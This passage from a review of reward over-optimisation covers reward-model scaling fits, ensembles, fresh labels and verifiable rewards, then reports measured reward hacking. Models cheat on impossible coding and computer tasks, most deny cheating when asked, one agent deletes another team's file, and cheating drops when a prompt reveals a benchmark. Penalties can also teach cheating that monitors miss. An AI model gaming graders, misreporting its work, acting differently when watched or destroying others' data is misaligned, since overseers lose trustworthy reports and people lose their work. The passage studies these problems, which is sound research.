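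Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score each time. A constant plus a multiple of √(log M) fitted these peaks closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A curve based on log M often fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. The formula still needs testing with training that changes the model and with human preferences.

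### Several scorers and fresh labels

Developers can also train several reward models and give an answer a high reward only if all of them score it highly. Suppose three models each give an ordinary answer 5 points, but give a padded answer 9, 8 and 4. The padded answer has the higher average, 7 to 5, but would earn less than the ordinary one if the reward were the lowest of the three scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the general principle as lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain.

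This doesn't help when all the reward models make the same mistake. If the people who supplied the preferences favoured long answers, all three models may give the padded answer 8 or more. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when the labels were noisy. *PIRA* describes the protection as partial, and *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that training or running several reward models often takes more computing power.

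Another option is to collect new human preferences on the agent's latest answers and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up from one round to the next. Splitting the training into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, then adds

βd log k

to the final gold score. In the reinforcement learning example, training to a distance of 7.4 in two rounds instead of one would raise the score from 1.11 to 1.88.

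This estimate is probably too optimistic. The formula implies that ten rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would gain ten times as much as one round, but gains can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. Fresh labels also can't correct errors that people keep making, such as preferring answers that only look right.

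### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, the developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes a set of tests. This removes the errors of a learned score, but passing tests is still a proxy for working software. An agent can earn the reward by writing code that passes the tests but does not otherwise work.

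Anthropic has measured this with coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These are the shares of attempts in which each model cheated:

| Impossible task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
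| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less on every test, but its cheating rates on impossible tasks don't show how often it cheats on tasks it can solve. Telling a model not to cheat did not replace better training, since Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks when told not to.

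A developer can also use a monitor to flag cheating during training and penalise it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that the penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, GRAFT could prevent even kinds of cheating the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

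### How often current models exploit graders

Researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking, meaning that a system earns a reward in a way its designer wouldn't endorse. The term is broader than over-optimisation, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* limits to a measurable drop in quality according to a better judge.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

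By December, companies' models differed widely in how often they cheated. The AI safety company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. If each scenario had only one variant, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% would be about four runs out of 125, so the order of the best models means little. The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be chance.

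Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers harm to other people's work. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using. The cheating rates therefore include behaviour other than exploiting a scorer.

The same models can look much worse on another test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a benchmark that tempts models to take shortcuts. On average, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The findings come from a few days' work and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that a low cheating rate on a recognisable test may not carry over to ordinary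 use.

Companies have also reported improvements without isolating which remedy caused them. OpenAI changed several things for GPT-6 Astra, including the composition of its training data and the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The better grading may account for only part of that difference, because OpenAI made the changes together and the flags cover more than reward hacking.

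### Language models in the applicant's place

Language models can also face a classifier on a person's behalf, for example when a loan applicant asks a chatbot what to change. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised them how to divide their effort between features, without seeing the decision rule. The researchers compared the advice with the best response of someone who estimates the rule from its slope and faces a quadratic cost of effort. The table shows the average increase in the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1:

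| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Predicted income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the best-response model is a reasonable approximation of how people behave when they follow a chatbot's advice. That seems fair for hiring, law school and public assistance. But advice that raises a person's score more than the best response would isn't necessarily better, because the extra effort may outweigh the benefit.

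The conclusion doesn't hold for loans. The best response was mainly to take out more property loans, which the rule rewarded even though the researchers assumed that these loans don't make people more likely to repay. The rule also rewarded a lower monthly income. GPT-5 instead advised people to reduce their debts and earn more, and its average advice was further from the best response than doing nothing.

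This is sensible advice for an applicant who can't see the rule, and it may also suit the lender. In a version where a neural network determined who was creditworthy, GPT-5's advice raised people's qualification score by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the best response. In the version where the lender's own rule determined who was creditworthy, the advice made almost no difference. Chatbots may therefore steer applicants towards what lenders usually want rather than towards the quirks of a particular rule.

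The advice also varied from person to person, although the best response was the same for everyone, and it usually spread effort more evenly than the best response did. Ebrahimi and colleagues' human participants made a similar mistake when they divided their preparation time. But GPT-5's advice for law school put almost all the effort into the admission test, while the best response also gave substantial weight to university grades.

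The simulated people followed the advice exactly, so the study doesn't show what real applicants would do with it. Still, a designer could ask the most popular chatbots for advice on a planned rule and check whether people can improve the features the chatbots recommend.

Some researchers also use language models to simulate the people being classified. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gradient Barrier*, developed a method in which a language model simulates both how people change their features and how the designer adjusts the rule. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) tests whether a model can learn from examples in its prompt to reproduce the changes that a known best-response formula predicts. Researchers still need data on real people with either approach, because a model that imitates the formula will also imitate its mistakes.

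*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared language models with people in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The models deviated from the theoretical solution in the same ways as people, but they deviated more strongly and varied less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews studies in which models match people's behaviour on average but become more predictable as they get more capable. A designer who tests a rule on simulated applicants may therefore also underestimate how much real people differ in their ability to game it, and so give easily gamed features too much weight.
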